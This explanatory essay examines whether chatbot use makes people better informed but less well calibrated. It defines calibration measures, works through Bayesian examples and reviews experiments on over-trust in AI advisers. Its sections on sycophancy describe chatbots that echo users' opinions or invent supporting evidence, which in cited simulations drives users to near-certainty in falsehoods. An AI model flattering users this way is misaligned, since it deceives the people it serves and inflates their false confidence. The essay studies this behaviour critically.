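# Why LLM use may make people better informed but less well calibrated

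## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use LLMs to answer users' questions in fluent prose, whereas a search engine returns a list of pages to read.

People who consult a chatbot often give more correct answers than they would alone. Some researchers also claim that these people's confidence rises more than their accuracy. If both claims are true, chatbot users know more but are worse at judging how reliable their knowledge is.

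Either half of the claim can be true without the other. Suppose a chatbot raises someone's accuracy from 60% to 75% and their confidence from 64% to 76%. They are better informed and also better calibrated, because the gap between their confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 4 points to 1. A chatbot that is wrong can lower accuracy while raising confidence. The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) deliberately created that situation by using questions about small visual details in films that the model nearly always got wrong. They are therefore relevant to whether LLM use makes people less well calibrated, but cannot support the claim that it makes them better informed.

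We also need to distinguish what people know with an LLM from what they know without one. A student using a chatbot might name nine out of ten capitals correctly and be 90% sure of each answer, which is perfect calibration. The next day, without the chatbot, the same student might name five but think they had named eight, because they mistook the assisted answers for things they had learned. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a similar pattern, in which chatbots help people spot misinformation while they are using them, but regular use may weaken their ability to spot it unaided. Accuracy with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of what people know without it.

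### The measures

Most of the vocabulary comes from psychologists who study metacognition, a person's monitoring of their own thinking. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A person is well calibrated if 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right, and the percentages also match at other levels of confidence. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) compares such a person to a weather forecaster whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains.

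*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, when the result is positive. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. Since this is a difference between two averages, it can hide bad calibration. For example, a person might give half their answers at 50% confidence and half at 90%, and be right 70% of the time in both halves. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so their overconfidence is zero, even though every rating is off by 20 points.

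*Overestimation* is believing that one got more answers right than one did. Researchers measure it with one question after the task. A person who thinks they solved 17 problems out of 20, but solved 13, overestimates by 4. The answer is hard to interpret, though, because a single rating cannot distinguish a general reluctance to mark oneself down from an inability to tell which answers were wrong, as Fleming and Lau point out. Researchers also use terms differently. A review of research on older people, *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, treats a single estimate and item-by-item ratings as two ways of measuring calibration. Moore and Healy, whose 2008 work on overconfidence introduced much of the current terminology, distinguish overestimation from overplacement (ranking oneself too high against other people) and overprecision (being too sure that a belief is accurate).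 Overprecision is the most persistent of the three, and the other two are smaller where it is present.

*Discrimination* is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are on average. It is usually measured by the area under a curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If someone gave two right answers with 90% and 70% confidence and two wrong ones with 80% and 50%, the right answer had the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

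Discrimination depends only on the order of the ratings. Adding five points to every rating raises overconfidence by five points but leaves the AUC unchanged, so a person can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Fleming and Lau give the invented case of a woman who is right 60% of the time and rates each of her right answers at 90% and each of her errors at 80%. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points. Yet her AUC is 1, and anyone who knew how she rated her answers could pick out every error. A person with the same accuracy who rated every answer at 60% would not be overconfident, but the ratings would give no clue about which answers were wrong.

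Comparing discrimination with and without AI is tricky because the same person tends to show better discrimination on an easy task than on a hard one. A chatbot that makes the task easier may therefore improve the AUC without changing the person's insight. Fleming and Lau address this by comparing a person with an ideal observer at the same level of performance. A ratio of 0.7 then means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person rates their confidence. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* similarly warns that an apparent difference in confidence between two groups may be an artefact of one group performing better than the other.

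People act on their confidence when they decide whether to answer a question. *Suspending judgment* is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", when one's evidence is too weak. For example, Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. A participant who left the box blank had suspended judgment, but one who typed "green?" had not, despite the question mark.

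How sure someone should be before answering depends on the stakes. In some of these experiments, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering made money on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Someone who answers when 30% sure, and is right 30% of the time, is well calibrated but bad at suspending judgment. Saying "I don't know" less often isn't necessarily harmful, because if a chatbot is right three times in four, a person who would otherwise have passed should take its answer. Marcoccia and colleagues agree that following AI advice is usually rational, and they picked questions on which it wasn't, to rule that out as an explanation for their result.

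*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines the *calibration gap* as the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. If the model internally gives an answer a 70% probability of being correct and readers think it is 90% likely to be correct, the gap is 20 points, though the model's 70% may itself be wrong.

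### A worked example

The *Brier score* combines accuracy and confidence in one number. Each answer is assigned 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared difference between that value and the confidence in the answer, written as a fraction, so lower is better. For an answer given with 80% confidence, the squared difference is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

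Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time at 64% confidence, and with AI is right 75% of the time at 88% confidence. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that every answer within each condition has the same confidence. The expected Brier score is then accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + overconfidence².

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Confidence | 64% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 4 points | 13 points |
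| Accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | 0.2400 | 0.1875 |
| Overconfidence squared | 0.0016 | 0.0169 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.2416 | 0.2044 |

With AI, this person's accuracy rose by 15 points and their confidence by 24, so their overconfidence more than tripled. They became better informed but less well calibrated, and their overall score still improved. They would have to be about 98% sure of everything before the score fell back to where it was without AI.

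The formula covers the special case in which a person gives every answer the same confidence. Fleming and Lau's general version also subtracts a third term, resolution, which measures how well a person's confidence separates answers that are right more often from those that are right less often. This term is zero when confidence never varies. A person who could tell good answers from bad ones without AI, and lost some of that ability with it, would gain less than the table indicates.

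A better Brier score also doesn't show whether the person is better off, because that depends on how they act on their confidence. Suppose that checking an answer takes one unit of effort and always catches a mistake, and that an uncaught mistake does as much harm as losing six units. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in six. Without AI, the person is 64% confident, so they check every answer and spend 1 unit per question. With AI, they are 88% confident, so they see a 12% risk and skip the check. The true risk is 25%, so they lose 1.5 units per question on average, 50% more than they spent without AI. If they had known they were right only 75% of the time, they would have kept checking. But if an uncaught mistake did only three units of harm, skipping the check would lose 0.75 units per question on average, less than the effort of checking, and the same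 13 points of overconfidence would do no damage.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who write about AI and overconfidence may mean any of three things, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

1. *People who use AI are overconfident.* To show this, researchers need only a group of AI users, questions with known answers, and a confidence rating. It is also the least interesting version, since overconfidence is what studies of human judgment typically find with no AI in sight. The person in the example was 4 points over before opening a chatbot.

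2. *AI users are more overconfident than people working without AI.* This takes a no-AI group: participants who do the same task, and answer the same question about confidence, without AI. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* makes a comparison of this kind, and there the unaided decision makers showed the closest match between confidence and accuracy. If people choose for themselves whether to use AI, though, the groups may differ from the start. Those who reach for a chatbot might be surer of themselves to begin with, or worse at the task.

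3. *AI use causes the difference.* For this, chance has to decide who gets the AI, or in what order the same people work with and without it. Even a good experiment of this sort covers one task and one model. And if the no-AI group had no help of any kind, the result can't show that there is anything special about chatbots, because a search engine or a self-assured friend might have had the same effect.

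Testing the "better informed" half of the claim also requires measuring how comparable people score without AI. A high score among AI users is not evidence of a gain without that comparison.

### Who has made the argument

Psychologists had the core of the idea before chatbots were in common use. *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) argued from eight experiments that outside assistance makes people overconfident because they lose track of how much of a success was their own. The argument was about assistance in general and did not depend on the help coming from a chatbot.

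The earliest clear statement of the combined claim about LLMs appears to be in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, from September 2024. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help, and concluded that "while AI can improve task performance, it leads to overestimation of performance". "Leads to" is the third and strongest claim, but the design supports only the first, because people were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Every participant used ChatGPT, and the comparison group without AI was an earlier sample that other researchers had tested. The lead author's university also used causal wording when it announced the research, under the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

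Other psychologists have been more careful. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, distinguishes discrimination from calibration and notes that people and LLMs are both overconfident. It suggests only that a confidently worded answer "may" inflate a non-expert reader's confidence.

Philosophers have approached the question through trust. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue that LLMs generally give accurate responses, but that users still find it hard to match their trust to how trustworthy the system is. As an example, they report that in March 2023 one of them asked Google and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google correctly answered 1503, while ChatGPT answered 1802. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that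 the ordinary ways of judging an unfamiliar source don't work for chatbots. A reader may reasonably take it as a good sign when an author writes like a physicist, but a chatbot can write like one whether or not the physics is right. Users also can't look up a reliability figure and adjust to it, because accuracy varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the version of the model.

Magnus's argument is a reason to expect bad calibration, but not specifically overconfidence, because a user who can't tell how reliable a source is might also trust it too little. Heersmink and colleagues argue that a system that converses smoothly and calls itself "I" invites more trust than it deserves. Their argument is about trust in the chatbot's output, which is similar but not identical to a person's confidence in their own answers.

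Renstrom (2026) takes the idea further in a commentary for the Boston radio station WBUR, writing that overvaluing AI erodes people's abilities, "both cognitive and metacognitive". This is a claim about lasting damage. People can be poorly calibrated while using a tool and still judge as well as ever without it, so evidence of poor calibration during use is not evidence of lasting damage.

Other writers, by contrast, expect chatbots to improve what the public believes. The philosopher Dan Williams calls LLMs a "technocratising force" because, he argues, they return to experts the influence that social media had moved to the crowd. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes this passage with approval. Williams's essay appeared on 3 March 2026, and by the end of that month the *Financial Times* had run a similar article by John Burn-Murdoch (Language Log, *AI ↔ Social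 Media?*, 2026). Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots on questions of policy and society and found that all of them nudge people towards moderate positions closer to those of experts.

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes media that make people's pictures of the world diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from media that make them converge, such as American network television in the 1960s. Matthews puts chatbots in the second group because a model behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it context. He also admits that the television consensus was narrow and slanted.

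The optimists are talking about what people believe and the psychologists about how sure they are of it, so both can be right. A person might adopt the expert view from a chatbot without the experts' doubt, and would then have more accurate beliefs but worse calibration. The two camps' concerns overlap in Matthews's main reservation, which is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user leaves them no more accurate but gives them a reason to feel surer.

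## Theory: how an adviser can raise accuracy and damage calibration

Users can become more accurate but less well calibrated simply by relying on a good adviser and overestimating how good it is, which even sensible people can do.

### Trusting a good adviser too much

Suppose a user answering two-option questions alone is right 60% of the time and knows it. An AI is right 75% of the time on the same questions, but the user believes it is right 90% of the time. Assume their mistakes are independent, so the AI is just as accurate on the questions the user gets wrong as on the others.

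The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The user's 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. To get the new odds, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong.

If the user's answer is right, the AI agrees with it 75% of the time. If it is wrong, the AI agrees 25% of the time, because with only two options, an AI that is also wrong must have chosen the same answer. Agreement should therefore triple the odds that the user is right, but the user thinks the figures are 90% and 10% and multiplies the odds by nine. When the AI disagrees, the same factors count against the user's answer, which started with odds of 1.5. The odds in favour of the AI's answer should then be 3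 ÷ 1.5 = 2, but the user puts them at 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6.

| | AI agrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 55% | 45% |
| Answer the user gives | Their own | The AI's |
| User's odds | 13.5 | 6 |
| User's confidence | 93% | 86% |
| Warranted odds | 4.5 | 2 |
| Warranted confidence | 82% | 67% |

Over all the questions, the user's accuracy rises from 60% alone to 75% with the adviser, while their average confidence rises from 60% to 90%. Their overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, therefore rises from zero to 15 points.

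A user who knew the AI's true accuracy would also side with it in every disagreement, because its 75% accuracy is still higher than their own 60%. They would give the same answers and be right just as often, so the excess trust worsens calibration without reducing accuracy. It doesn't hurt discrimination here either, because both users are more confident when the AI agrees with them than when it disagrees. The expected Brier score is 0.240 without the AI, 0.205 with excess trust and 0.182 with correct trust, so excess trust loses about 40% of the improvement that correct trust would give.

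Overestimating the AI does lower accuracy when the user's own knowledge varies from question to question. On a question where they are rightly 80% sure, they should overrule an AI that is right 75% of the time. If they believe it is right 90% of the time, they switch to its answer when the two disagree, and their accuracy on such questions drops from 80% to 75%. If the user and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement should raise the odds that the answer is right by less than a factor of three, and the user's confidence is further off than the table shows.

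Experience would correct this user only slowly, because agreement is a poor guide to the AI's quality. They expect the AI to agree with them on 58% of questions and should see 55%, a difference that would take well over a thousand questions to notice. An expert who is right 95% of the time would expect 86% agreement and see about 73%, which they could notice within about fifty questions. Someone who is guessing agrees with every adviser half the time, so they can't learn anything about an adviser's quality from agreement.

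In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss two-option reasoning questions with an AI that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. A separate group had got only 47% of the questions right, so people could learn almost nothing about which AI they had from whether it agreed with them. Trust also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

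### When the extra confidence does harm

Suppose the user acts without checking whenever they are more than 85% sure. Alone, they are 60% sure, so they check every answer. With the AI, they are 93% sure when it agrees with them and 86% sure when it disagrees and they adopt its answer, so they check nothing. But only 75% of the answers they act on are right, and only 67% are right when the AI disagreed with them. A user who trusted the AI the right amount would be 82% sure when it agreed and 67% sure when it disagreed, and would still check every answer.

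As in the earlier example of checking, the same overconfidence can also be harmless. It matters only if the threshold lies between the confidence the evidence supports and the confidence the person has. Here, the threshold would have to be between 82% and 93% when the AI agrees, and between 67% and 86% when it doesn't.

In practice people also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from the theory of searching for hidden objects. An AI's draft contains a defect with some probability, and a worker who reads steadily takes five minutes on average to find it if it is there. A defect takes ten minutes to fix if the worker finds it, but a missed defect takes up ten hours later. The best plan is to check until only about 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect. A worker who thinks the error rate is *m* times lower than it is stops early and lets through *m* times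 as many defects. The user in the example expects errors 10% of the time and gets them 25% of the time, so *m* is 2.5. By Lijo's formulas, they spend almost five minutes less on checking but lose about three minutes overall, counting the time taken up by missed defects.

A worker who trusts the AI ten times too much loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who trusts it ten times too little loses only about seven.

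Less checking doesn't prove overconfidence, though. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who know exactly how good the AI is but still check less than their employer would want, because they bear the effort of checking while the employer loses more from a mistake. In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker can't spot the AI's mistakes and doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, the paper's formulas give the worker a return of 3.1 units for delegating the task and 2.0 for doing it by hand. Delegating lowers the employer's return from 6.75 to 4.9. This worker is perfectly calibrated, so anyone who treats skipped checks as a sign of misplaced confidence has to rule out such cases.

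*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI answers raised both people's accuracy and their overconfidence. Its appendix models when the added overconfidence cancels the benefit of the added accuracy in decisions about how much to invest in an answer.

A person picks an answer that is right with probability *p*, but believes the probability is *p* + *b*, where *b* is their overconfidence. They choose an amount *e* to invest. The investment pays *v* per unit if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. Each further unit costs at least as much as the one before. The person invests until the next unit costs (*p* + *b*)*v*, the return they expect from it. They should have stopped when the next unit cost *pv*, its true expected return, so overconfidence leads them to invest too much.

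If the amount invested is fixed in advance, overconfidence does not reduce the return, and any gain in accuracy raises it. If people invest more when they feel surer, overconfidence always lowers their true expected return. When an AI raises accuracy and overconfidence by the same small amount, people lose overall if *e* < 2*be*′, where *e* is the amount they invest, *b* is their existing overconfidence, and *e*′ is how steeply investment rises with confidence. This happens when they invest little but respond strongly to feeling surer. Even a gain in accuracy alone can hurt someone who is already overconfident, because it leads them to put more money into a project in which they have already invested too much.

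Suppose the user from the example can make an investment that costs 1 per unit at first and more after that, and that pays 1.2 per unit if their answer is right. Alone, they expect 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 per unit and invest nothing. With the AI, they expect 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so they invest. The true expected return is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.90, less than the cost of even the first unit, so they are worse off than before despite being right more often.

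With the exponential cost curve that Sun and colleagues use as their special case, the user benefits overall once the payoff for a right answer exceeds about 1.6 per unit. With a cost that rises linearly from zero and a payoff of 1 per unit, the true expected return is (*p*² − *b*²)/2. This user's return rises from 0.18 to 0.27, and would have reached 0.28 without overconfidence. Overconfidence can cancel the gain in this model, but the danger seems to lie mainly in projects that were barely worth doing to begin with.

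### Where the extra confidence might come from

So far the excess trust has been an assumption. Researchers have proposed several explanations for it, and for related errors that the algebra leaves out. Most of these explanations predict that AI users will feel too sure, which makes them hard to tell apart, but they differ in what would remove the extra confidence.

The simplest explanation is that people think AI is more accurate than it is. If so, an AI's answer of "B" should raise confidence as much on its own as with a paragraph of explanation, and telling people the AI's true accuracy should correct their overconfidence. One experiment suggests that people given a figure may even rely on the AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their own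 accuracy only from 37.0% to 49.8%, so they must have rejected a good deal of useful advice.

People may also mistake good prose for good evidence. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had trouble spotting logical contradictions in fluent, well-structured answers, and tended to fill the gaps themselves. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State experiment in which a more conversational chatbot made people less wary of machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". To isolate the effect of fluency, a researcher could show two groups the same wrong answer from the same named AI, with polished prose for one group and clumsy prose for the other. If overconfidence comes only from trusting the source too much, both groups should be equally confident in the answer.

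A chatbot's single answer can also hide disagreement among its sources. If five independent web pages are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an answer they all give is almost 99% likely to be right, but one backed by only three of them is 70% likely to be right. A chatbot that reports only the majority view is right 84% of the time, and its user can't tell the two cases apart. The user could be perfectly calibrated by being 84% sure of every answer, but would have lost discrimination. If this explanation is right, showing people the split should help most on contested questions and hardly matter where the sources agree.

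People also learn that they don't know an answer by struggling with a problem and getting stuck, and an instant reply takes away that chance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) makes this argument about students, citing earlier work by Koriat and Bjork in which people were strongly overconfident about material that felt fluent. If the lost effort causes overconfidence, having people attempt a question before they see the AI's answer should reduce it, even if the AI's wording and reputation stay the same.

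Some people may confuse having access to an answer with knowing it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between beliefs that come from a reliable source and beliefs whose reasons the believer understands, and argues that reliable LLM answers discourage people from seeking the second kind. Someone who mistakes access for knowledge could be wrong only about how well they would do without the AI. The error would show up when they predicted their score on a later, unaided test, perhaps even on questions they had never asked the chatbot.

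A clear explanation can create a similar illusion. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they understand how a zipper or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies this to chatbots and cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but predicted its decisions poorly. If this account is right, an answer without an explanation should create little of this illusion, and people's confidence should collapse when they try to explain the answer in their own words.

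Two studies give some support to the first of those predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised confidence but not accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the assumptions made by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer. People found the agent's errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Neither study shows whether confidence rose because of an illusion of understanding or because the text was fluent, since the explanations supplied both.

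Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, combines several of these ideas in a model called *metacognitive decoupling*. The model is an alternative to the popular claim that AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves the most. Koch tracks the work a person produces, their understanding of it, their opinion of their own ability, and their calibration. In this model, AI improves the work far more than the understanding, and people judge themselves by the work, so their self-assessment diverges from their actual ability.

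The model leads to testable predictions. Koch expects the drift to be worst where work is easy to judge on the surface but its reasoning is hard to inspect. Explanations that show where the user's reasoning differs from the AI's should improve calibration, while merely fluent ones should mostly raise confidence. Tools that complete the whole task should leave people less able to do it without the tool.

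But the definition is loose. If self-assessment rises as much as the share of right answers, people are well calibrated about their assisted work and wrong only about what they could do alone. The definition explains overconfidence in assisted answers only if "output" means how good the work looks. Koch also counts cases where calibration stagnates, so someone who becomes more accurate and no more overconfident could fit the definition.

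### When the adviser echoes the user

Sycophancy breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose that half the time the AI repeats the user's opinion, and otherwise answers as before. It now agrees with a right answer 87.5% of the time and with a wrong one 62.5% of the time. Agreement should therefore multiply the user's odds of being right by only 1.4, raising their confidence from 60% to 68%.

Suppose this user correctly believes that the AI is right 75% of the time when it isn't told their opinion. When it agrees with them, they will treat the agreement as independent evidence and be 82% sure. Over all questions they are 78% confident and right 67.5% of the time, so they are overconfident by about 11 points even though they don't overrate the AI's knowledge. The problem disappears if they keep their opinion to themselves when asking, which it wouldn't if the cause were too much trust in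 AI.

The figure of one-half is only illustrative. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite tests by Fanous and colleagues in which models behaved sycophantically in 58% of cases but switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 15%. Some agreement is also legitimate, since a user's opinion is evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats Bayes' rule as the ideal standard for how far a model should move towards that opinion. But even a model that met this standard could mislead a user who took its agreement as a second opinion. The agreement would partly reflect what the user had just told the model, so the user would be counting their own view twice.

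Batista and Griffiths prove a related result about examples. A user sees some initial data, picks a hypothesis that fits, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would return new examples drawn from reality, and with enough of them the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples from the user's own hypothesis, but the user treats them as real. Averaged over the hypotheses users might pick and the examples they would then see, the probability of each hypothesis stays the same as before the chatbot replied, so users as a group learn nothing. But each user who sticks with a hypothesis sees it confirmed repeatedly and becomes surer of it.

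The test case is a classic puzzle in which people guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The true rule is "three even numbers", and a user guesses "even numbers rising by two". Suppose that only one in 20 even triples rises by two. A user who starts out undecided between the two rules and then sees the chatbot's example, 8-10-12, will multiply the odds on their guess by 20 and be 95% sure. A second such example takes them above 99%. Both examples fit the true rule, and the user has reasoned correctly from a false assumption about how the chatbot chose them. People in the accompanying experiment behaved roughly as the theory predicts. An unmodified chatbot raised their confidence, but few of them found the rule.

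*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations about a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the user voices an opinion in line with their current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one gives whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing evidence if necessary. The paper measures how often users become 99% sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds. It treats that level of confidence as a threshold for action, at which someone might, for example, cancel a vaccination.

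This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of all conversations when every reply was. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence lowered the rate but didn't eliminate the effect, because a chatbot can still flatter by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users also helped only partly. Warned users were most at risk from moderately sycophantic chatbots, because they soon recognised the extreme ones and discounted their replies.

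In these simulations, the unwarned user has a false belief about the chatbot and becomes overconfident for much the same reason as the user who believed 90%. The warned user knows how the chatbot works and is unsure only how often it flatters. Bayes' rule keeps such a user calibrated on average across the chatbots they think possible, so they become 99% certain of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred. For warned users, then, Chandra and colleagues found that sycophancy makes a rare failure more common, not that it causes general overconfidence. Even a rare failure can matter a great deal when a billion people use chatbots.

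### If the models get better

Much of this depends on AI being worse than people think, which may not last. If the AI in the first example improved from 75% to 90% accuracy, the user's confidence levels of 93% and 86% would be exactly right, with no change in the user. If it reached 95%, the user would be underconfident.

Something like this may already have happened with Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports that when the AI company Oumi tested them on 4,326 factual searches, they were 85% accurate with the Gemini 2 model and 91% accurate with Gemini 3. A user who assumed 90% accuracy throughout would have been overconfident by five points with Gemini 2 and about right with Gemini 3.

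Research on older kinds of automation suggests that trust can lag behind reliability. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on a diagnostic aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect a machine to be flawless and react strongly when it isn't. Whether this carries over to chatbots probably depends on how often users find out about the errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, trust fell only when users found out about them.

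One reply to the objection is that trust may rise along with reliability. The user in the example put the odds of a correct answer at 9 to 1 (90%) when they were 3 to 1 (75%). Suppose the AI improves to 95% accuracy, or odds of 19 to 1, and the user still overestimates the odds threefold. They will then believe the odds are 57 to 1, or about 98%. The gap between belief and accuracy, the usual measure of overconfidence, has shrunk from 15 percentage points to about three. But the user now gets almost three times as many errors as they expect (one in 20 answers instead of one in 58), up from 2.5 times before. That ratio can matter more than the gap to someone deciding whether to check a contract or a dose.

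The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. People are more complacent about highly reliable systems, and in one experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, they noticed more failures when the system was less reliable. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a model in which people make less effort as the AI improves, and tested it with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. According to a summary on the Innovation Growth Lab website, recruiters with the worse AI spent more time and effort on each résumé and judged applications more accurately than those with the better AI.

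An adviser's answers can become harder to check as they become more accurate. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that, among correct AI Overviews, the share whose linked pages didn't fully support the answer rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Someone who follows the links would more often fail to confirm a correct answer, and might reasonably give up on checking.

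This second reply is mainly about discrimination. Rare and well-hidden errors give people little warning when they are wrong, but they don't make people overconfident on average.

Average accuracy can also mislead, because people choose what to ask. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers lean on AI more for harder and less predictable tasks, even where it is less accurate. An AI that scores 95% on a benchmark might score 80% on the questions people bring to it, and they would need feedback on many of those questions to find out. With the costs Lijo assumes, for example, a worker should stop checking only when fewer than about one draft in 118 contains a defect. To establish that with 95% confidence, they would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

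## Experiments from before chatbots: more information and internet search

Decades before chatbots, psychologists found that people who get more information about a question often become much surer of their answer but only slightly more accurate, if at all. Later experiments tested whether looking things up with search engines leads people to overrate their own knowledge.

### More facts about the same question

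In a 1973 talk to a finance audience, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers. The fullest account of the design is in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter Richards Heuer wrote for intelligence analysts. Each handicapper looked through 88 facts from a typical form chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they most wanted. For each of 40 real but disguised past races, they then ranked the top five horses four times, with more of their chosen facts each time, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

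Collins reports in *Additional information* that with five facts, the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to do so 19% of the time. They were almost perfectly calibrated, and they did better than chance, since each race had ten horses. Their accuracy stayed at 17% with ten facts and with 40, but their confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%.

With more facts, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all of them became more confident. They also judged races a second time, and according to an extract from the talk, which Big Al (2020) posted as *Study of Horse Handicappers*, their two rankings disagreed more when they had more facts. So the extra information affected their answers without improving them overall.

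The flat accuracy is less surprising because the handicappers had put the facts they thought most useful first, so the later ones should have added little. Eight people and 40 races also give only 320 predictions at each level of information, so chance could easily move accuracy by two points or more, though that is too little to explain overconfidence of 13 points. A more serious problem is that the handicappers always went from few facts to many, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the same race for the fourth time.

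Stuart Oskamp's 1965 study of clinical judgment has the same weakness. Oskamp tested whether psychologists are right to feel surer as they work through a case. According to the CIA chapter, 32 psychologists with varying experience read a file on a relatively normal person in four parts, each covering a period of the person's life. After each part, they answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. Their confidence rose strongly from part to part, but their accuracy hardly improved.

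Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, avoided the problem by giving different information to different people. In four experiments, participants predicted the results of professional basketball games from each team's win record and the half-time score. Half also saw the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident, and they believed it helped, but it made predictions worse because people relied less on the statistics and tended to back familiar teams against the odds. When the fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less.

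Hall and colleagues therefore found a case in which more information left people worse informed. Among the older studies, *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) most closely matches the claim about chatbots. In one of its three experiments, people who knew college football well predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They started with six statistics per team and received six more at a time until they had 30. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) reports that accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and confidence from about 68% to 79%, so overconfidence grew from 5 points to 12.

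By a rough calculation from those numbers, the added overconfidence would have cancelled almost all the benefit of the added accuracy. If the fans had given every prediction the average confidence, their expected Brier score would have been 0.2356 with six statistics and 0.2355 with 30. Real people's confidence varies between games, so the true scores would differ somewhat.

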